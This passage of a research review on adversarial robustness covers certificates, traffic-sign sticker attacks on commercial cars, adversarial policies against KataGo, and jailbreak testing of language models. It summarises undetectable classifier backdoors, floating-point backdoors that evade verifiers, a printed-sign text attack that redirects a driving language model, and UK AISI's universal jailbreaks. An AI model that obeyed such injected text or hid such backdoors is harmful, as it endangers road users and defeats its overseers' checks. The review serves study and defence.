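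A small calculation shows the effect. Let n be 3,072, let each value of the centre be +1 or −1, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 4. A learner uses one example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. Its accuracy is over 99.9% without an attack, but falls to about 2% if an attacker may change each input value by 0.5. Averaging the weights over ten examples raises accuracy under attack to 99.8%. The noise in a single example gives every weight a small error. Random noise in new inputs mostly cancels when multiplied by these errors, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once.

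The theorem supports the claim that too little data can prevent robustness, but not the claim that robust classifiers do not exist. It also covers only one artificial distribution. For another, with two-valued pixels, Schmidt and colleagues found that rounding each value before classification removed the need for extra data.

Experiments agree with the theorem. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with a suitable architecture on 50 million points from the two spheres, and it learned a perfect boundary. When they trained it on one million points, its estimated error rate was at most 10⁻¹¹, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the range that avoids all errors. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. The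 gains from synthetic images on RobustBench fit this explanation.

### How large a smooth network must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, linked robustness to the number of weights. Suppose a network with p weights fits m training examples with n values each, including labels that are partly random. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must then satisfy

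L ≥ √(mn/p).

The law assumes that inputs are scaled to a length of about 1 and concentrate like a bell curve. A smooth function then stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it is very unlikely to match a random label. Matching many random labels requires a large set of functions to choose from, and therefore many weights.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, mn is about 154 million, so a fit with L near 1 would need at least that many weights. With 1.5 million weights, L would be at least 10. This seems to explain why small networks are fragile.

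But the usual budgets require far less smoothness than an L near 1. A CIFAR-10 image is typically about 14 away from the average image in ℓ2, so a budget of 0.5 is about 1/28 of that distance. An L of about 28 could therefore be enough, and the formula then requires only about 200,000 weights. This figure is rough because the formula omits constants. Real images also vary in fewer independent directions than they have pixel values, which should lower the requirement further.

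The law also does not apply to a network that does not fit random labels. A LipNeXt network, whose Lipschitz constant L is at most 1 by design, will fail to match some training labels if it is too small. The law therefore limits small networks that memorise their data, and a large network can satisfy it and still be easy to attack.

### The cost of finding and checking a robust classifier

Even where a robust classifier exists and the data suffice, finding it may take too much computing time. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2019) proved that for a broad set of tasks, relatively few examples are enough to learn a robust classifier if one exists and computing time is unlimited. They also built a task on which a broad family of learning algorithms can quickly find an accurate linear classifier, but no algorithm in that family can find a robust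 one in a reasonable time. The task is artificial, so the result proves that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is the obstacle for images.

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) showed that attacking a ReLU network is NP-hard, while training one to be robust is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, even with a single training example. Most computer scientists believe the second level is strictly harder. An attacker needs to find one damaging change to an input, but the developer needs to find weights for which no damaging change exists, so checking each candidate set of weights requires its own search for attacks.

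Like the NP-completeness of verification, the result concerns the hardest cases, which developers can avoid by choosing networks whose design makes certificates cheap.

Marro and Lombardi also found a way to reverse the asymmetry. Their defence, Counter-Attack, attacks every input and rejects it if a small change would alter the prediction. The defender then has to do one search per input, while the attacker has to do a nested search for an altered image that is misclassified and has no successful attack nearby. An exact search for every camera frame would be far too slow for a car, and a quick approximate one would give no guarantee.

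Checking can also be hard because the developer may be dishonest. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) starts from a result by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), who showed that someone who trains a classifier can hide a backdoor that lets them control the output with a tiny change to any input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. The backdoor can be removed when honest training would have produced a linear function or a low-degree polynomial. For large modern systems, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* describes robust training as "far from reach" and the theory needed for provable guarantees as even further behind.

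A manufacturer that buys a network therefore cannot rule out such a backdoor by testing alone. A valid certificate rules out any backdoor triggered by a change to the certified input within the certified radius, no matter who trained the network.

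## Tests on physical and deployed systems

Attacks such as PGD change pixel values directly in a stored image. Someone who wants to fool a car's camera usually has to change the scene in front of it, which the camera records from many distances and in changing light. A pattern that fools a network in one stored image may fail under these conditions. However, a sticker can change the pixels it covers by any amount, not just by 8/255.

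### Printed patterns and other physical attacks

To make a printed pattern work from many positions, an attacker optimises it over a range of views. If p is the pattern, x the scene and t a view (a combination of distance, angle and lighting), the attacker looks for

max over p of the average over t of L(f(t(x, p)), y).

The search follows gradients as PGD does, but the limit is usually on the pattern's area instead of the size of each pixel change.

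In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues designed stickers that made a network read stop signs as speed limit signs. Attacks from 2019 and 2022 hid stop signs from object detectors, which are networks that locate and label the objects in an image. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the original papers' success rates as 63.5% for the 2018 attack, 60.5% for the 2019 one and 98.8% for the 2022 one. These rates are averages over camera frames for a network tested on its own.

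*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The researchers made altered speed limit signs without access to the car's network, and report that the signs consistently fooled the system in real driving.

According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Sato and colleagues put patterns on the road that made automated lane-centring systems leave their lane within a driver's reaction time. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes black-and-white stripes that make a vehicle misjudge distances. A stereo camera calculates distance from how far an object shifts between its left and right images. If all the stripes look alike, the software can match a stripe in one image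 with the wrong stripe in the other.

An attacker can also interfere with the camera itself. *AD$^2$* (2026) includes an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture. The researchers simulated the blur in software, so their experiment does not show how hard it would be to cause the blur with sound on a moving car.

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tried the 2018, 2019 and 2022 attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands in the United States. Car makers keep their networks secret, so the researchers designed each sticker against one of two public detectors and tested whether it also worked on the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph signs, but most of the cars recognised only one of the two. This left five pairs of car and sign, or 30 combinations across the three attacks and two detectors.

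For each combination, the team drove past the sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs and the other 28 failed in all three, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against networks that the attackers had not used to design their attacks.

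In both successful tests, the same car failed to detect a stop sign. One test used the 2018 attack, which had fooled unfamiliar research networks only 18.9% of the time, so a commercial system can be easier to fool than a research model.

The average of 6.67% would be misleading in a worst-case assessment, because an attacker who knows the target's car model could rent the same one, try all six stickers for a sign and use one that works. One of the five pairs of car and sign was fully vulnerable to such an attacker.

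The failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so these cars had far more time than usual to detect the sign. The researchers also had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code. Three failures are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as 63%. The researchers argue that results without variation need no further significance tests, but three runs are too few to reveal much variation.

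The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That share counts every car sold by five brands, but for four of them the paper tested only one model, so "at least" is unjustified.

### From a missed frame to a dangerous event

The researchers showed each of the four cars a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. An attack needs to succeed only once to make a car that remembers signs register a false one, but to hide a real sign it has to work at every moment when the car could register it.

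Suppose the car has m separate chances to register a sign, and the attack succeeds at chance i with probability fᵢ. If the chances are independent,

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, a real sign stays hidden only 3% of the time, while a false one appears 97% of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues used a version of this formula to re-evaluate the hiding attacks on the detectors for which the attackers had designed them:

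| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a system with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| 2019 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| 2022 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The 2022 attack worked on 89% of frames within five metres of the sign but on only 3% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would detect the sign and store it in memory. The false sign from the 2019 paper had an estimated success rate of 87.6%, although it had looked much weaker than the hiding attack when measured frame by frame.

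These estimates are rough because successes at neighbouring distances are probably not independent. Memory also cannot explain all the results on real cars, because the car without memory withstood every attack and the car that two attacks defeated had memory.

An earlier study by the same group, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), used simulation to test how detection errors affect a car's movement. The group filmed printed stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often four detectors found them. They then fed these detection rates into a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software. In ten runs for each setting, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the car never ran a stop sign, although the strongest attack had a success rate of 71.2% on the detector alone.

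Most of that 71.2% miss rate came from the detector's own limits, because it could not find even an unaltered sign more than 20 metres away. Averaging the measured rates for unaltered signs over the same distances gives a miss rate of 66.4%, so the sticker added only about five points. At shorter distances the car usually detected the sign before it had to brake.

The simulation may also have been too favourable to the car, because it dropped detections at random from frame to frame. A real sticker tends to cause long runs of misses, which are harder for a tracker to compensate for.

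When the researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the sign's changing size in the image as the camera approaches, the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks therefore failed more because they were designed for the wrong target than because the rest of the system provided any general protection.

The danger of a steering error also depends on how long it lasts. *UniAda* (2026) reports steering errors above 3.5° on 96.3% of attacked images. If the front wheels of an ordinary car held that angle for a second at 50 km/h, the car would move about two metres sideways. If the error lasted one frame at 30 frames a second, the car would turn by only 0.6°, which steering correctly on the next frames could undo.

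Newer driving models that read text may be open to more direct attacks. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* describes CHAI, an attack by Burbano and colleagues that optimises the wording, colour and position of a sign. It succeeded 81.8% of the time against DriveLM, a driving model that processes images and language. In one test, a sign reading "Turn left" made the model choose to turn across a crossing with pedestrians on it.

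Ismail (2026) notes in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that the researchers used simulations and a miniature car, and that existing vehicles are not necessarily in danger. Ismail adds that a car that misses a stop sign can still brake for crossing traffic, but a text instruction may lead the model to override such precautions.

### Proofs and real arithmetic

Certificates also may not hold for a deployed system. A verifier normally proves a property of a network that computes with exact numbers, but real chips round their results. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity showed that a malicious developer can use this difference to hide a backdoor.

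Single-precision numbers have 24 significant binary digits, so a chip that uses them rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

In double precision, both sums equal 1. A neuron that computes such a sum can therefore detect which precision and order of addition the chip uses, and a developer can connect it to other neurons that change the network's answers.

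The researchers added neurons of this kind to a network that classifies MNIST digits. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy depended on the order of additions. With one common software library on a graphics chip, this version classified 0.11% of images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

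They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images, including several based on β-CROWN, a method related to the competition winner α,β-CROWN. The networks contained four kinds of backdoor:

| Trigger | Configurations that detected the backdoor |
|---|---|
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 4 of 10 |
| Order of additions, hardest | 0 of 10 |
| Precision different from the verifier's own | 0 of 10 |

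The hardest order-based backdoor never activated in the eight computing set-ups the researchers tried. They argue that a verifier should still detect it because developers can rarely list every order of additions their hardware might use.

For an honestly trained network, the danger is much smaller. If a verifier proves that the correct class leads by at least 0.01, and rounding can change that lead by at most 0.0001, the proof still holds. But the developer has to establish the limit on rounding errors, and a purchased network may contain neurons designed to magnify them. Such a network could have a backdoor triggered by the chip it runs on, even if a certificate rules out backdoors triggered by small changes to an image.

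Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds remain valid if the verifier uses exactly the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions as the deployed system. This is feasible on a chip that always performs the same operations in the same order. Many graphics chips vary the order between runs, and the researchers offer no practical verifier for those chips. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, and others have developed methods for it with bounded rounding errors.

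### The dispute over the value of certificates

Even a correctly computed certificate may give users a false sense of security, because it can be valid for a wrong answer. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues point out that an image can still receive a certificate after an attacker has pushed it well inside the wrong class. They conclude that users get reliable information only when an input has no certificate.

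Cullen and colleagues warn that attackers can use certificates as a guide. If the certified radius is 0.3, an attacker can skip every change smaller than that. They therefore want only trusted users to have access to certificates. Restricting access would not hinder an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute the same radius.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend certification in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* One of them, Fredrikson, later co-wrote *LipNeXt*. The 2023 paper proves that a network's expected accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget is at least its certified robust accuracy. The proof assumes that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart and that no permitted change alters the true label. The human study of CIFAR-10 suggests that the second condition fails for some images at 8/255.

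The objection about certified adversarial examples is much weaker if the attacker can change an image by at most ε. Suppose a system accepts only images with a certified radius of at least ε, and an attacker within that limit changes an image x into x′. If the system accepts x′, the network assigns the same class to every image within ε of x′. That includes x, so the attack has not changed the prediction, and the system does not need to detect it.

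The attacker can still make the system reject an image by moving it close to a class boundary, and the network may already have misclassified the original. Rejections would be frequent even without an attack, since LipNeXt certifies the correct class for only about 56% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255.

Cullen and colleagues accept that a prediction cannot change within the certified radius. Their stronger objection is that real attackers have no reason to stay within that radius or use that norm. For example, an ℓ∞ certificate at 8/255 guarantees protection against ℓ2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget on RobustBench. They also fear that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other security measures.

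Like Croce and colleagues, Mangal and colleagues treat resistance to small norm-bounded changes as a minimum requirement. They add that a formal proof needs an exact description of the permitted changes, and that nobody can write such a description for "every image that looks the same to a person". A second network could judge whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. The difficulty of describing these changes is a good reason to study norm bounds, but it is not evidence that attacks on a manufacturer's product will stay within them.

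### Changes outside the norm bounds

Many harmless changes to a scene are very large in these norms. If an image shifts by one pixel, a value at the edge of a black letter on a white sign can change by its full range, which is about 32 times the 8/255 budget. A sticker that covers 2% of a 224 × 224 colour image and changes each value under it by 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 27, whereas the largest radius in LipNeXt's ImageNet results is 1.

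Mangal and colleagues describe proofs for rotation that limit the angle instead of the pixel changes. A verifier can divide the range from −5 to +5 degrees into narrow slices and calculate the lowest and highest value of each pixel within a slice. It then tries to prove that the class stays the same for all those values. If every slice passes, the proof covers the whole range of angles, but only for that image and for rotation in the plane of the picture. It doesn't cover a sign that leans away from the camera, which changes shape in a different way.

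Uniform changes in brightness are easier to verify. If the same amount b is added to every pixel value, a verifier can treat b as a single unknown and check all values in a range such as −0.1 to 0.1, even though a change of 0.1 is three times the usual ℓ∞ budget. Shadows and glare affect different parts of an image differently, so a proof for uniform brightness does not cover them.

An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within one region of the image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) uses this restriction by classifying an image many times with different parts masked. The masks are large enough that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If the network classifies the clean image correctly under every pair of masks (630 pairs for 36 masks), a voting rule guarantees the correct label after a patch attack. The guarantee doesn't hold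 for patches larger than the masks are designed to cover, and it applies to classifying an image, not to detecting every object in a street scene.

No simple formula fully describes weather. A developer can write a formula for simulated fog or snow and prove that a network withstands it within stated limits, but the proof covers only what the formula can produce. Real snow also sticks to lenses, hides lane markings and changes how other drivers behave. Separate proofs for two changes also don't cover both at once, so a network proven to withstand 5 degrees of rotation and a brightness change of 0.1 separately may fail when they occur together.

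### What incident records can show

A well-documented attack on a vehicle in use would show that the attack is possible outside a laboratory and what harm it can cause. A single case could refute a manufacturer's claim that such attacks cannot work. But to estimate how often attacks succeed, investigators would also need to know how many had failed, and failed attempts rarely leave a record.

Successful attacks are easy to overlook. If a sticker hides a stop sign and a car drives through the junction, the failure looks like an ordinary detection error. The attacker may have removed the sticker by the time anyone investigates. To confirm the cause, investigators would need the camera images and the exact version of the network. If they recognised one successful attack in 20 on average, they would still have a 5% chance of recognising none out of 58.

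Public records can also omit weaknesses that manufacturers know about. Wang, Xie and colleagues told the makers of all four cars about their results but agreed not to publish which model had failed.

Attackers also have less reason to target a car whose driver is watching the road, because a false reading on the dashboard does little damage. In their hazard analysis, Pavlitska and colleagues give attacks on perception the worst rating for controllability, because cars at automation Level 4 and above have no driver to take over. Years without a reported attack on cars with attentive drivers would therefore be weak evidence that cars without them won't be attacked.

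## Tests of game-playing and language systems

Tests of image classifiers limit the attacker to small pixel changes or to a sticker of a certain size. Game-playing and language systems have no comparable limit, since an opponent may make any legal move and a user may type any text. A cap on the number of words an attacker may alter would work poorly, because a single "not" can change the right answer and a real attacker would ignore the cap. Tests of these systems therefore measure how often attacks succeed and how much time or computation they take.

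### The attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which two players surround territory and capture each other's stones. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches ahead from the current position. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

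Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and it had to follow the normal rules of Go.

The first adversary took 20 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip) to train, 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting KataGo to end the game while behind on points. When a rule restricted when KataGo could end the game, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

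The researchers trained another adversary against the version with the new rule, and it exploited a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

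Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. Wang and colleagues estimated this at 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts it at 10%.

The adversary plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. It wins only by exploiting a specific blind spot, which other programs share. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without training against either. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

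### Three defences against new adversaries

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness.

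They then trained new adversaries against each defended network, and every defence failed:

| Defence | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the network's | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022 network) | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
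| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024) | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| Training on cyclic positions (May 2024) | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

All the adversaries in the table used variants of the cyclic attack. People see only subtle differences between the variants and find them about equally easy to defend against, but the networks did not generalise from one to the next. Another adversary found a completely different trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones. This adversary beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but won less often against deeper search.

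The May 2024 network lost more often than its predecessor, although it had trained on more cyclic positions. It may have faced a better adversary, since each win rate measures only how often a network loses to the adversaries tried so far.

The compute totals in the table include training the earlier adversaries from which each new one started. Someone who already had those would need much less. By the paper's figures, training the adversary that beat the May 2024 network took about 290 GPU-days beyond its predecessor, or 0.7% of the compute used to train the network. The transformer's figure is above 100% because Tseng and colleagues trained that network only briefly, to about the level of a top human player.

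The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the nine-round network in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096. The nine rounds also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With equal search, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one. Robust image classifiers similarly lose accuracy on clean images.

Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They suggest that training on a much larger collection of attacks might work if researchers could find those attacks more efficiently, but nobody has shown this for Go.

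### Why Go is a strong test

Some explanations for image classifiers' failures do not apply to Go. The rules of Go determine who has won, whereas some altered CIFAR-10 images no longer match their labels, so a classifier may be right to change its answer. Go also has a perfect strategy, as does every finite game without chance or hidden information, so the impossibility of robust play cannot explain KataGo's losses. The difficulty is learning such play with the data and computation available.

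KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games, so general weakness can't explain its vulnerability to attack. It trained by playing against an opponent that was trying to win, and its developer knew which attack to expect. If greater average skill were enough to produce worst-case robustness, it should have done so in Go.

The experiments are limited evidence about other systems. The attacker could play huge numbers of games against an unchanging copy of the program, which the operator of an online service could prevent. All the defended networks also learned by playing against themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect that this causes the blind spot, but they did not test other training methods.

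Tseng and colleagues had no ε to use, so they needed another way to define robustness. One of their definitions uses the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games without using more computation per move than its opponent. For a share of 50%, this amount can't exceed the computation used to train the program, because a copy would win half its games against the original. A successful adversary trained with less computation lowers this upper bound. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the bound is 9% of the computation used to train it, and the true figure could be far lower.

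### Redwood's test of high-stakes reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a language system avoid one kind of failure almost completely. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the system had to continue a three-sentence story excerpt with a sentence in which nobody got hurt. One language model proposed sentences, and another, trained as a classifier, rejected those that seemed to introduce an injury. The system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

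The researchers made the classifier so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers rated the sentences it accepted about as highly as unfiltered ones. A story can continue in many ways, so the classifier could reject some good continuations and still leave others of similar quality. A filter that discarded a quarter of a doctor's correct answers would be much harder to accept.

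Even before adversarial training, the classifier was very reliable on ordinary inputs. Of 100,033 new story snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these, or 0.08%. If each snippet with an injury counts as one demand on a safety function, that rate falls in the range for SIL 3, the second-strictest level in IEC 61508. But with only two failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%, extending into the less strict SIL 2.

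Paid contractors who could write any text they liked found failures within minutes. The researchers trained the classifier on almost 19,000 snippets from three rounds of attacks and measured the average time per failure again:

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on ordinary inputs | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Time to find a failure, without a tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
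| Time to find a failure, with an editing tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The ordinary test could not detect the improvement because both versions failed too rarely. In the attack test, failures became about twice as hard to find, but one person without the tool could still find about ten in an eight-hour day.

The remaining failures also seemed milder, though one researcher judged only ten examples per classifier. Among these, the worst text that the original classifier had accepted mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst for the final classifier only implied that someone's father had died. But members of the team found failures that were more blatant than the contractors' were, so more skilled attackers would probably find failures faster than the contractors did.

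### Expert effort against language-model safeguards

Developers of large language models train them to refuse harmful requests and often add programs that monitor conversations. The most serious failure of these safeguards is a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Every system tested would therefore have failed a requirement that no universal jailbreak exist.

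The effort needed to jailbreak some systems has risen sharply. AISI compared two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using a publicly known weakness. The second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times the effort.

That comparison covers only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some other recent systems. Models with published weights were especially hard to protect. AISI also found that getting answers to harmful requests was often much easier outside biology, so a developer that reports only its best-defended category may give a misleading picture of the whole system.

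Expert hours also become a less stable measure as attackers automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Developers also automate the search for weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to one chip running for 80 years, to search for universal jailbreaks. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, the company reproduces each reported jailbreak, fixes it and tests again.

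Even so, according to Penligent, a security vendor, the same card reports that outside experts at AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, and expected further testing to uncover similar ones. If this account is accurate, a very large automated search had still left some failures that people could find within hours.

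*Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests that the model failed to refuse therefore fell almost fivefold. These figures do not account for other safeguards that might stop harmful answers.

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why a refusal rate per request understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

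The Astra system card states that OpenAI tested the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and attacked it again with its latest automated tools. The old jailbreaks show whether previous repairs still work. The new attacks matter more because, in the Go experiments, a KataGo network that had become almost immune to the original adversary still lost to later adversaries.

### Model size and inference compute

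Larger and more capable language models are not reliably harder to attack. Using results from a public attack competition, UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to a selected set of attacks. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers put into them.

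*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights. Increasing the size from 0.5 to 7 billion weights gave strong protection against an attack that requires a lot of computation, but almost none against one that requires little. An attacker would choose the second attack, so the larger model was hardly safer in the worst case. All three models are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current models.

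Developers can give a model more computation while it answers, usually by letting it reason for longer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, reports that this made the o1-preview and o1-mini models significantly more robust to many kinds of attack, without the usual loss of ordinary performance. The extra computation did not weaken some kinds of attack. The paper also notes that making models larger without adversarial training had brought little or no robustness.

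*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that longer reasoning improved models' robustness or left it unchanged when attackers saw only the final answer, but consistently reduced it when they could also see the reasoning.

How much extra computation helps against attacks also depends on training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra computation could improve answers to ordinary inputs without improving answers to attacked ones. The gains on attacked inputs were large only when training had already given the model some ability to follow its security instructions on those inputs.

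KataGo's search uses extra computation in a similar way, and it also helped only partially. Increasing the search from 4,096 to ten million visits, a factor of about 2,400, reduced the cyclic adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%.

### What a failed search for jailbreaks supports

Developers' frameworks and the EU code of practice call for "sufficient" safeguards, so these measurements don't clearly show whether a model meets that standard. But if a company had promised that experts would need at least 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak, the model that AISI broke in just over seven hours would have failed.

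Suppose testers spend 100 hours on a model and find no universal jailbreak. If testers like them find such jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 3/n rule for tests without failures gives 95% confidence that the rate is at most three per 100 hours, or one every 33 hours. The result is evidence of how much effort such testers need, but it does not rule out a universal jailbreak.

A popular model also faces far more than 100 hours of attack. At the highest rate consistent with the test, 1,000 equally skilled attackers working ten hours each would find about 300 jailbreaks. An attacker who finds a jailbreak can publish it, and others can then copy it with little effort. AISI's expert needed only ten minutes to jailbreak the first model because someone had already published its weakness.

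The test is more useful for comparing two versions of a model, if the testers have the same skill, tools, access and time for both. It can also support a claim that less skilled attackers will probably fail without outside help, if the developer quickly fixes the jailbreaks that others publish.

Conclusions about robustness can change greatly when testers search harder or differently for attacks. One adversary that Tseng and colleagues trained against the nine-round KataGo network stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, winning 4% of its games at 4,096 visits. A tester who had run only that attack could have reported that the defence worked. Another adversary, with about five times as much training, won 59% of its games against the same network.

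## Meeting a requirement with a system built around the network

A network that attackers can fool may still be usable if the rest of the system catches its errors. Engineers often build reliable machines from less reliable parts by duplicating a part or adding a simple device that shuts the machine down. Brau (2025) suggests in the workshop talk *Certification of Adversarial Robustness* that a stand-alone AI model may never make a critical system safe enough. Whether other equipment can make it safe enough depends on what the standards allow and how often the parts fail together.

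### What the standards ask of each component

Meyers and colleagues left attack detectors out of their experiments because they read IEC 61508 as requiring every component to comply on its own. Omron's *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?* (2025), which reproduces the IEC's own explanation, contradicts this by stating that a SIL is not a property of a component. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* (2025) adds that software has no SIL apart from the system it runs in. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) notes that a system can be more reliable than its parts.

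However, a weak element still limits the whole system. IEC 61508 grades each element's protection against design mistakes as a systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4, and a safety function needs a capability that matches its SIL. Reeve (2014) explains in *Systematic Capability for Elements* that redundancy can raise this grade only one level above that of the weakest element. Two sufficiently independent SC 2 sensors count as SC 3, and adding a third SC 2 sensor does not raise the grade further. If a network's development process does not qualify it for SC 1, it has no grade for redundancy to raise. Its maker could instead rely on a record of reliable use, but retraining the network would undermine that record.

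ISO 26262 has a similar rule called ASIL decomposition. A developer can divide a safety requirement between two parts and give each a lower ASIL. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists three permitted splits: D into C and A, D into B and B, and C into B and A. The standard also allows D to be split into D and QM, where QM stands for ordinary quality management with no ASIL. This last split would let a conventionally programmed monitor take on all of ASIL D, but the monitor would then have to keep the car safe even when the network is completely wrong.

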